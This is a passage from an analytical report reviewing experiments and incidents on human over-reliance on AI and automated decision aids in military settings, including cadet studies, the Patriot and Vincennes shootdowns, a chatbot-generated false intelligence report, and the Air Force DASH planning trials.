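Participants may have deferred to the robot because they thought it was good at the task or because they felt they ought to obey it. Holbrook and colleagues infer that belief in its competence was at least part of the reason. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at this task at an average of 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The higher they rated the robot relative to themselves, the more often they deferred to it. This pattern would not be expected if they had obeyed the robot purely as an authority.

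Changes in confidence give weaker support. In the second experiment, participants who switched to the robot's answer became slightly more confident, going from 50 to 54 out of 100, as expected if they thought the robot had caught a mistake. In the first experiment, the confidence of those who switched stayed at about 48.

Participants rated the robot after the task, so one who had deferred to it several times may have rated it highly to justify doing so. The talking robots also applied some social pressure. If a participant withdrew after agreeing that a site contained enemies, the robot could reply, "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?" But the text-box machine made no such remarks, and people deferred to it nearly as often, which favours the explanation based on competence.

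Giving way was also more reasonable than it looks. Suppose a participant is right with probability p and an adviser with probability r, and their errors are independent. In a task with two options, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The chance that it is the adviser is

r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

When a participant and a robot adviser disagree, the robot is more likely than not to be right if it is more accurate than the participant. A participant who is right 72 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 80 per cent of the time should put the chance that the robot is correct in a disagreement at about 61 per cent.

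A participant who believed the robot was accurate was mistaken, but she had almost no way to discover this. Two independent judges who are right with probabilities p and r agree in a share pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) of cases. A robot that was right 72 per cent of the time would have agreed with an equally accurate participant in about 7 of the 12 trials, whereas this one agreed in 6, a difference too small to notice.

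The experiments are therefore good evidence that people judge a machine competent for very weak reasons, but not that they would keep trusting it after seeing it fail. A soldier who learned after each exercise which targets had been real would be much more likely to find out that the machine's advice was guesswork.

Even without feedback, participants were somewhat selective about when they deferred to the robot. In the first experiment, those who kept their answers had been more confident in them (66 out of 100) than those who changed them (49). People in both experiments were also more willing to abandon an identification of enemies than one of civilians, so the robot talked them out of an attack more easily than into one. This is somewhat reassuring, though a simulation cannot show how strong the reluctance to attack would be in combat.

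### The label "extensively tested"

The effect of telling people that a system has been tested is easier to study than the effect of a humanlike manner, because an experimenter can change a few words and leave everything else alone. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wingtips and the shape of the tail.

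After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then got advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The adviser had either undergone "extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was "still undergoing testing".

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The stronger description raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 points for the human. The AI label had no consistent effect, as people changed their answers most often for the human analyst with the stronger description, but more often for the AI with the weaker one. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer a half-trained algorithm to a half-trained analyst.

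People with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to follow the algorithm when it was described as having finished its testing, but the description made little difference to those with below-average trust. A claim of testing may therefore mainly strengthen the trust of people who already like the technology and do little to win over sceptics.

Knowing a little about AI also seemed to make people more willing to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent as scores rose, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but don't yet recognise its limits.

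This is plausible, but the figures include both people who abandoned a right answer and people who corrected a wrong one, so the peak may not be where over-reliance was greatest.

Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right, independently of how they described the adviser, so on average the "extensively tested" algorithm was no more accurate than the one still in training. Any extra willingness to follow the tested adviser therefore came from the description alone, which makes the experiment a clean test of authority.

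### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured over-reliance using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer against a guide.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
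|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong-advice rounds, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Regression estimate, wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

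The published rates of 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians are low partly because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Removing those rounds would roughly halve the totals and double the rates, which explains why the regression gives higher figures. The regression covers only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and complete data, and it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. On either measure, the AI misled cadets less than half as often as civilians.

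The figures for rejecting correct advice seem to include people who already agreed with it. The nearly identical rates of about 45 per cent therefore do not show that the two groups were equally reluctant to take good advice.

The researchers' description of the adviser affected cadets more than the matched civilians. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with the "extensively tested" description and 4.6 per cent with the weaker one. For civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. These rates are uncertain because the paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, without explanation. The difference in rates between the two descriptions is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

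Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgement, since thorough testing is a sound reason to trust a system. That would hold in service if the claim of testing were true. In the experiment, however, the claim was as unfounded as before, and it made the cadets nearly twice as willing to change their answers. Officers who have learned to respect test results may be easier to mislead with false or outdated ones. Results from testing "under these conditions", as the description put it, can become outdated when an enemy changes the conditions.

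### Whether training explains the gap

The cadets' results could mean that military education protects people from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues favour this explanation but acknowledge they cannot prove it. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the study suggests such training could be effective. He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

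A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they were right 77 per cent of the time, while civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. By the rule given earlier, people should defer to an adviser who is right more often than they are, so cadets should demand a much more accurate adviser than civilians should. Cadets would therefore be harder to mislead even if they knew nothing about AI.

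The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone whose true accuracy is 60 per cent will get all five right about 8 per cent of the time. Part of the apparent effect of attending West Point may therefore be a difference in skill.

Cadets were about half as likely as civilians to change their answers, whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. After AI advice, cadets changed their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds and civilians in 12.1 per cent. After human advice, the figures were 6.1 and 11.1 per cent. This also counts against the explanation that cadets had learned something specific about the weaknesses of algorithms, which should have made the gap wider for AI advice. They seem to have been harder to sway in general, perhaps because they were more skilled or more confident.

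Cadets did know more about AI, averaging 0.41 on the background index against 0.25 for civilians. But in the regression, neither the index nor attitudes to AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, so something else about the cadets must account for the remaining gap. It could still be military training in making decisions, but it could also be the kind of person West Point admits.

The groups differed in other ways too. Women made up 28 per cent of the cadets and 57 per cent of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets finished the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

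The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not require knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. This is convincing for recognising aircraft but less so for judging AI advice, because by 2025 chatbots had given many people direct experience of plausible but wrong answers.

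Testing the same cadets before and after a course on AI would be more informative, especially if the academy chose at random who took the course first. Researchers could then see whether the course reduced errors, and whether it did so by improving cadets' judgement or by making them ignore more advice.

A course that teaches cadets to reject wrong labels may not help them notice missing ones. The aircraft experiment measured only commission errors, because it asked for an answer in every round. Wrong answers also had no consequences for the cadets, and it is hard to guess whether real danger would make them more careful or more dependent on the aid.

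### Earlier evidence from military participants

Kahn and colleagues describe their results as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". The claim is defensible if it means they were the first to measure how often military participants abandon a right answer because of wrong AI advice. It is doubtful as a broader claim, because others had already tested how soldiers and officers respond to unreliable automation.

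*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) tested 22 US Army drone operators in the Army's simulator. Each operator spent an hour searching a busy civilian area while software raised alerts about possible enemy armoured vehicles. For half the operators, 90 per cent of the alerts were correct, and for the other half, 70 per cent were. The operators had to check each alert and report whether a vehicle was there.

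The groups did not differ on two standard trust questionnaires. On one question, operators with the better software said they were more willing to believe the system over themselves when uncertain. The researchers recorded how operators used the software but did not report how often operators confirmed false alerts. The study is therefore earlier evidence about trust in a military population, but it does not measure over-reliance.

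Wilson and colleagues held their sessions in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. The most tired operators trusted the accurate software more than the other operators did, and the inaccurate software less. Wilson and colleagues conclude that fatigue made people more sensitive to accuracy, which contradicts the idea that tired operators simply defer to software. But they divided 22 people into six groups, so a few unusual individuals could have produced the pattern.

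They also describe under-reliance in service. Operators of the Army's Shadow drone sometimes reject its highly reliable automatic landing system and land manually, which involves a complicated checklist and more chances for error. Military training evidently does not guarantee that people will use reliable automation.

A study of experienced fighter pilots is more encouraging. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes how the Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons and colleagues put 13 pilots in a cockpit simulator, where they monitored four drones at a time and chose one for a strike. In some missions one drone was faulty. Earlier laboratory studies had found that one unreliable component can reduce trust in all the others, but these pilots continued to trust the drones that worked. Being able to make that distinction is useful, although the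 sample was small and, as in the Army study, trust is not the same as accepting advice.

The strongest challenge to the claim that the West Point test came first is an Australian study run months earlier, in August and September 2024. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds through the sight of a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot an approaching stranger. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of real object-recognition software, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

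The experiment directly tested whether false AI output leads military trainees into wrong decisions about lethal force. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants decided correctly, although with 81 people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It did not quite measure whether trainees accept advice, since the labels named objects and did not recommend firing.

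The object the stranger carried mattered far more. In one series of clips, he had either a rifle or a camera. At the higher video resolution, the published estimates imply that participants decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle but only about 29 per cent when he had a camera, which means they usually shot him when he had a camera. Correct labels could have prevented some of these mistakes but had no detectable effect, so the more serious problem here may have been under-reliance.

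Dobos and colleagues had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. Participants could also see the stranger, and people tend to trust what they see. A blanket warning may therefore protect operators from false labels but also lead them to ignore correct ones.

### Why the rates of deference differ so much

Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot in about 60 per cent of the cases where it disagreed with them. West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 4 per cent of all the easier rounds with AI advice. Comparing these figures is misleading because only the first is limited to disagreements. A fairer comparison is how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong.

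| Participants | Changed answer, share of all trials with advice | Changed answer, share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 135 students, robot experiment | 30% | 58% |
| 423 adults, online robot experiment | 35% | 67% |
| 9,000 adults, aircraft experiment | 23% | about 46% |
| 236 cadets, aircraft experiment | 14% | about 28% |

The rates for disagreements in the aircraft experiments are estimates. They assume that the random advice contradicted people half of the time and that people rarely changed an answer the advice had confirmed. The estimates also use the higher of the two published rates for cadets. Even so, most of the apparent gap disappears. Cadets were still the least likely to change their answers, but ordinary adults in the aircraft task changed theirs in nearly half of disagreements.

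Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how easily people could check the advice. In the robot experiments, the symbols had vanished before the robot gave its opinion, so participants could check it only against memory. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could compare visible features with a guide. People in the nine-country survey also changed their answers slightly more often when the aircraft was harder to see. The Australian trainees, who could watch the stranger throughout, showed no measurable response to the labels. Across these experiments, the evidence available to participants seems to have mattered more than whether the adviser had a face.

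The order of judgement and advice may also matter. Participants in all the robot and aircraft experiments gave a judgement before seeing any advice, and those in the aircraft test were reminded of their first answer. An operator who sees the word "hostile" before she has examined a contact has no answer of her own to defend, and the label may affect which features she looks for. Deference could therefore be more common at a real console than these figures suggest, and the cadets' low error rate may not hold there. The Australian labels did appear during the decision, but that experiment had no group that decided first, so it cannot isolate the effect of order.

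### Endorsement by the institution

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), a study of 62 American military cadets, comes closest to testing an adviser with official standing. Cadets on a strategy course worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice.

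After each cadet had chosen, the assistant advised minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice, and the proportion was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (49 per cent) or a human (48 per cent). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

No more than 8 per cent of the cadets' written explanations amounted to following the assistant's orders. Some cadets with a robot assistant wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but the robot group as a whole changed its choices as often as the human group. The dilemma had no right answer, so the changes were not errors. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and every cadet had met the assistant in an official course, so the experiment cannot show how much the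 assistant's official role contributed to the changes.

Research on obedience to people suggests that a military role could matter. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, officer cadets who disobeyed an authority figure's orders felt less in control of that act than civilians did, even when disobeying helped someone. The authority in the study was a person, not a machine, but if a commander has told staff to use an aid, rejecting its advice may feel a little like disobeying the commander.

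An experiment could separate the effect of a commander's approval from the effect of having to justify rejecting an aid's advice. Researchers would give all officers the same aid with the same record of accuracy, but tell only half of them that their commander had approved it. Some officers in each half would also have to explain each rejection in writing. If approval alone made officers accept more wrong recommendations, they would be treating it as evidence of accuracy. If they accepted more only when they had to justify rejections, the cause would be the burden of justification, and teaching them more about AI would probably not help.

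## Whether simulation findings carry over to operations

Most experiments on decision aids leave out several pressures, including a commander's endorsement. Participants also face no danger, seldom work when exhausted, and lose little by rejecting the aid's advice. Some of these differences probably make over-reliance more common in war than in a simulator, and others probably make it less common. Real incidents include the missing pressures, but they are poor evidence because nobody controlled the conditions or counted the occasions when operators handled the advice well.

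### What simulators leave out

The most important condition missing from the simulations is probably a long stretch without an error. In the vehicle experiments described earlier, the aids gave wrong advice in 10 to 35 per cent of missions. If an aid in service is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator handles 50 per shift, the chance that she sees no error in ten shifts is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent.

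If an aid is right more often in operations than in simulations, over-reliance will almost certainly increase. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants who saw the aid's full calculations accepted a larger share of its wrong advice when it was usually right. A display is also hard to monitor when little happens on it. *The Human Side of Automation*, an analysis for the US Army Research Laboratory (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), cites evidence that even highly motivated people struggle to do this for more than about half an hour. Designers often try to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean.

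Real stakes probably lower over-reliance, at least when operators have time to check. Loft and colleagues found that participants checked more often when a decision put more of their money at risk. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a fighter pilot in an earlier Pentagon research project who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. But an experiment with small sums of money and a single pilot's behavior are weak evidence about combat, where fear may leave people less able to check.

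The rarity of errors and the size of the stakes pull in opposite directions. Let q be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, s the share of errors that a check would catch, L the harm from acting on a wrong recommendation, and k the cost of checking. A check is worth making if

q × s × L > k

If the aid's error rate, q, falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 1,000, the loss from an error, L, must be 250 times greater to justify the same check. A wrongful attack easily meets that condition, so an operator who weighed both correctly would still check a very reliable aid before approving a strike. But operators learn on every shift how rarely the aid errs, and they may never see the harm an error can do.

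Fatigue probably raises over-reliance too, because checking takes effort, though this is little more than a guess. Wilson and colleagues found that tired Army drone operators did not simply defer to the software, but they studied too few operators to settle the matter.

Rank could increase or reduce reliance on an aid. An operator may hesitate to reject an aid that her commander has approved, but she may also ignore a correct aid if her commander has already made up his mind. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets had no superior officer in the room, so their results don't show which effect rank has.

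Punishing people for refusing advice very likely raises over-reliance, but the size of the effect is unknown because participants in experiments usually face no penalty for rejecting advice beyond a possible wrong answer. By contrast, one official said staff in the Israeli campaign in Gaza felt judged by how many targets they produced. An officer who expects to be held personally responsible for a wrongful strike has the opposite incentive, so over-reliance in operations depends heavily on which mistakes an armed force punishes.

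### Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley and colleagues trace such losses to "track misclassification problems", meaning that the system classified friendly aircraft as threats. Patriot's automation also protected troops. They note that the system intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators only monitoring it.

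Hawley and colleagues explain that air-defence crews once tracked and engaged each target themselves, but became supervisors of a mostly automated process as software took over more of the work. The researchers warn that supervisors can lose track of what is happening and that their skills can decay. Supervisors are then poorly prepared to step in when the machine fails, even though stepping in may be the main reason for having them there.

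The way designers divide the work can make this worse. If they automate everything they can, people are left with whatever was too hard or too expensive to automate. These tasks may not form a sensible job, and an operator who cannot see how they fit together will struggle to understand how the system works. She may also have too little to do, a condition few experiments on decision aids reproduce because they ask participants to make one decision after another.

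A study in which participants must approve each recommendation may underestimate how often errors get through in an automatic mode, where the action goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. Requiring approval is level 5, and allowing a time-limited veto is level 6, on the ten-level scale of automation that Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Thomas Sheridan.

The analysis draws mainly on earlier automation research, so it is an informed explanation of the shootdowns, not a measurement of how much the crews deferred to the system. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry into the loss of the Tornado partly supports this explanation. It found that Patriot crews had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system, and that this crew had about a minute to decide. However, the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and without a signal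 to show the mistake, even a sceptical crew might have fired.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship shot the airliner down about seven minutes later. The crew therefore had a heavy workload and very little time, the conditions in which critics expect people to defer to machines.

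The crew did not defer to the ship's Aegis system. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. One operator also reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which probably came from a different aircraft at the airport. Investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to unconsciously distort the data.

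Aegis correctly displayed the aircraft's height and transponder code, but the crew had to work out what kind of aircraft it was, and they reached the wrong conclusion. The claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis had identified an airliner is therefore slightly too strong.

### Why the two cases point in opposite directions

The Patriot crews accepted a machine's mistake, while the Vincennes crew acted against correct data. This difference is partly due to what each system gave its operators. Patriot supplied a classification, which a hurried crew could accept. Aegis supplied readings that the crew had to interpret, so their expectations could influence what they saw.

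Both crews expected an attack and had reason to fear that waiting would get people killed. Perhaps the pressure made them more likely to see a threat, whatever the system indicated. This bias would look like over-reliance when the system wrongly signalled danger, and like under-reliance when it correctly signalled safety.

In an invented example, a crew assesses 40 friendly aircraft. The aid wrongly labels 20 of them hostile and labels the other 20 friendly.

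| | Crew is calm | Crew expects an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "hostile" labels accepted, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Right "friendly" labels accepted, of 20 | 18 | 12 |
| All labels accepted, of 40 | 26 | 26 |
| Friendly aircraft treated as hostile, of 40 | 10 | 22 |

The number of friendly aircraft in danger more than doubles between the two conditions, but the crew agrees with the aid equally often in both. A researcher who measured only agreement would therefore conclude that danger had no effect on reliance.

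Two accidents are not enough to show that this happens in general. Holbrook's participants tended to spare the target instead, but no enemy was approaching them. An experiment could test the idea by telling half the crews that an attack on their own ship was likely and counting how often each group accepted "hostile" and "friendly" labels. Until someone does this, it would be risky to assume that findings from tasks without a threat apply to air defence.

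### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

The false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship dates from spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September. Their article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, gives more detail than Keating's retelling about how the analyst used AI.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

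The analyst evidently accepted a wrong answer, but the reason is unclear because no source described how busy the analyst was or what checks they made. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results. This could plausibly explain the mistake, but the analyst could also have misread a difficult document, as a tired colleague would have done without AI.

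The officers who planned the interception apparently did not know that AI had helped to produce the report. They trusted it as a familiar type of document, and can hardly have trusted it because it came from a machine. In nearly all the experiments described earlier, by contrast, participants knew when advice came from software and could have been more careful for that reason. When an analyst puts a chatbot's answer into a standard report, later readers do not get that warning.

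Officials caught the error just before the planned operation, when they looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered how the analyst had produced it. The episode is evidence both of over-reliance by one person and of successful checking by others, but it does not show how often either happens. If officials routinely caught such mistakes early, or routinely missed ones that did no visible harm, the public would probably never hear about them.

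CNN relied on four unnamed sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source said military planes were in the air. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon has not given its own version. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), it refused to comment, but Schuler writes that it did not reply.

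### AI in the Iran war and the strike on Minab

There is good evidence that American forces used AI in the 2026 war against Iran. The title of Seck (2026), *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, indicates that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, publicly credited one tool with saving aircraft during the campaign.

Figures for AI-assisted targeting come mostly from journalists. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that the Maven system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures measure capacity, not the number of targets attacked. If forces did attack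 5,000 targets in a day, the ten reviewers in the earlier calculation would have less than three minutes for each.

Much less is known about AI's part in the strike on the school in Minab. Three accounts of the cause have emerged:

- People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not reflect the school's presence, according to Military Times.
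- Investigators found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that military systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans and not AI, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

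These accounts are compatible, but they come from unnamed people or describe an investigation second-hand. To show that over-reliance on a decision aid caused the strike, an investigator would have to establish that an aid recommended the school as a target, and that someone saw the recommendation and approved it when a reasonable check would have exposed the mistake. None of the three accounts establishes this. Blaming humans does not rule out over-reliance, which is itself a human mistake.

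AI could also have contributed without recommending the school as a target. If software helps a force attack 1,000 targets in a day, staff have less time to notice an analyst's note about any one of them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point, saying that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Judging whether speed mattered at Minab would require knowing who reviewed the target, when, and for how long.

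The accounts of Minab also suggest a way in which experiments may be too optimistic. An operator can catch an error only if she has access to evidence against it. Roughly,

share of errors caught = share with contrary evidence in reach × share of those checked × share of checks that succeed

In the vehicle and convoy experiments, evidence that the aid was wrong was nearly always available, because researchers had put it on the map or in a message. An operator who checked 80 per cent of the aid's errors, and whose checks succeeded 90 per cent of the time when evidence was available, would catch 72 per cent of all errors in the simulator. If evidence were available for only 30 per cent of errors in the field, she would catch about 22 per cent with the same diligence.

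Checking an aid's recommendation against the same faulty database the aid used will confirm the mistake. If the Minab coordinates came from outdated intelligence, an operator could have reviewed that intelligence carefully and still approved the strike. To catch the error, the operator would have needed an independent source, such as a recent image or the note that someone reportedly missed.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

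The US Air Force has run a series of experiments that are closer to real work than most laboratory studies. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools with military operators. The Air Force then compares how people perform with and without the tools. It reported that in DASH 1, in spring 2025, AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

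DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing an aircraft and weapon to attack a given target. DASH 3, that autumn, covered broader plans, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Participants in DASH 3 came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

| | Staff without AI | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: time | 16 minutes for 3 plans | About 8 seconds for 10 plans |
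| DASH 2: valid plans | Similar to the AI tools | Similar to staff; 70% in one reported case |
| DASH 3: time | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3: valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

Officials described the quality of the DASH 2 plans differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the programme, told reporters that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both accounts can be true if the human plans also had faults.

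As an example of the errors, Claude said a tool might choose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. A planner who knows the weapon well might see the problem at once, but one who is new to it might think the plan looks ordinary.

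The results of DASH 3 look much better for AI. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, says his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. But the simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Since Claude's example of a faulty plan in DASH 2 involved weather, the 97 per cent figure does not show that developers had solved that problem.

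The comparison also put the human planners at a greater disadvantage than the figures show. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them unfamiliar problems to solve in an hour. Most had trained for air operations, but some problems involved ships or electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of this material so that its software could use it, and there may not be time to do that in a real crisis.

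Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. In the programme's model, generating plans is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

### What DASH did not report

The published results of DASH 2 and DASH 3 do not include how often operators caught a wrong plan, so they show what the tools can do but not how well people oversee them. The necessary data may exist, because an Air Force research unit recorded operators' performance and workload in DASH 2. Trust rose during DASH 3. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Treating them that way is sensible, but a participant's growing trust is not evidence that she would notice what an output gets wrong or leaves out.

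Faster planning makes oversight easier or harder depending on how commanders use it. With ten plans ready after eight seconds, a team that took the same 16 minutes as before could spend about a minute and a half checking each one. But two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking each solution to a single problem for 30 seconds would take two and a half hours. Operators would have to let software rank the plans and look only at the top few, so a ranking error could hide the best plan.

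Having many plans does bring one advantage. In the two-option tasks discussed earlier, rejecting right advice always meant making a mistake, but a planner who rejects a good plan can simply use another. If p is the share of plans that are valid, a the share of valid plans she rejects and b the share of invalid plans she rejects, then the share of the remaining plans that are valid is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

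If a planner rejects a larger share of the invalid plans than of the valid ones, the proportion of valid plans among those left will be higher than it was at the start. Suppose 70 of 100 plans are valid, and she rejects half of the invalid ones and a fifth of the valid ones. She is left with 56 valid plans and 15 invalid ones, so 79 per cent of the remaining plans are valid. Even if 97 per cent were valid at the start, the same rejection rates would raise the figure to 98 per cent. The argument that people should not override a reliable aid is therefore weaker for planning than for target identification, provided there is time to look at more than one plan.

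The Air Force has continued the series in 2026, starting with a larger experiment, called MASH, in May. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund describing "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed" but adding that the analysis is still under way. In July, another DASH put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force again collected workload data. Its research lead said that good teamwork between people and machines could free up operators' mental resources, though operators may not use the freed attention to check the machine's plans.

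Organisers of a future sprint could test fairly easily how well crews catch errors in AI plans. They could plant errors in some of the plans, such as choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and record how many flawed plans and how many sound ones the crews rejected. If crews caught half of 100 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, assuming that one catch did not make the next more likely. Running the test at the start and end of a long shift would also show whether tired crews caught fewer errors.

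## Design of the interface and the task

The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns cannot show whether an aid should classify a contact or only supply the readings. Experiments allow a fairer comparison because people can do the same task with each kind of aid. Experimenters have also tested several other ways to keep operators thinking for themselves, but most of these take time or attention, which busy operators lack.

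### Information instead of a recommendation

In an early study, Crocoll and Coury (1990) compared an aid that reported a target's status with one that recommended an identification. Participants used the aid, which was sometimes wrong, to identify and engage aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Its mistakes did more harm when it made recommendations, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*.

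Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people on a "sensor-to-shooter" task, which covers the steps between detecting a target and attacking it. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the aid listed possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Three other versions ranked all the pairings, named the best three, or named only the best one. The aid was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

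When the aid was right, recommendations improved accuracy more than the list of facts did, and they sped up decisions. Naming only the best pairing helped most. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation but not with the list of facts. It fell most with the aid that was right 80 per cent of the time.

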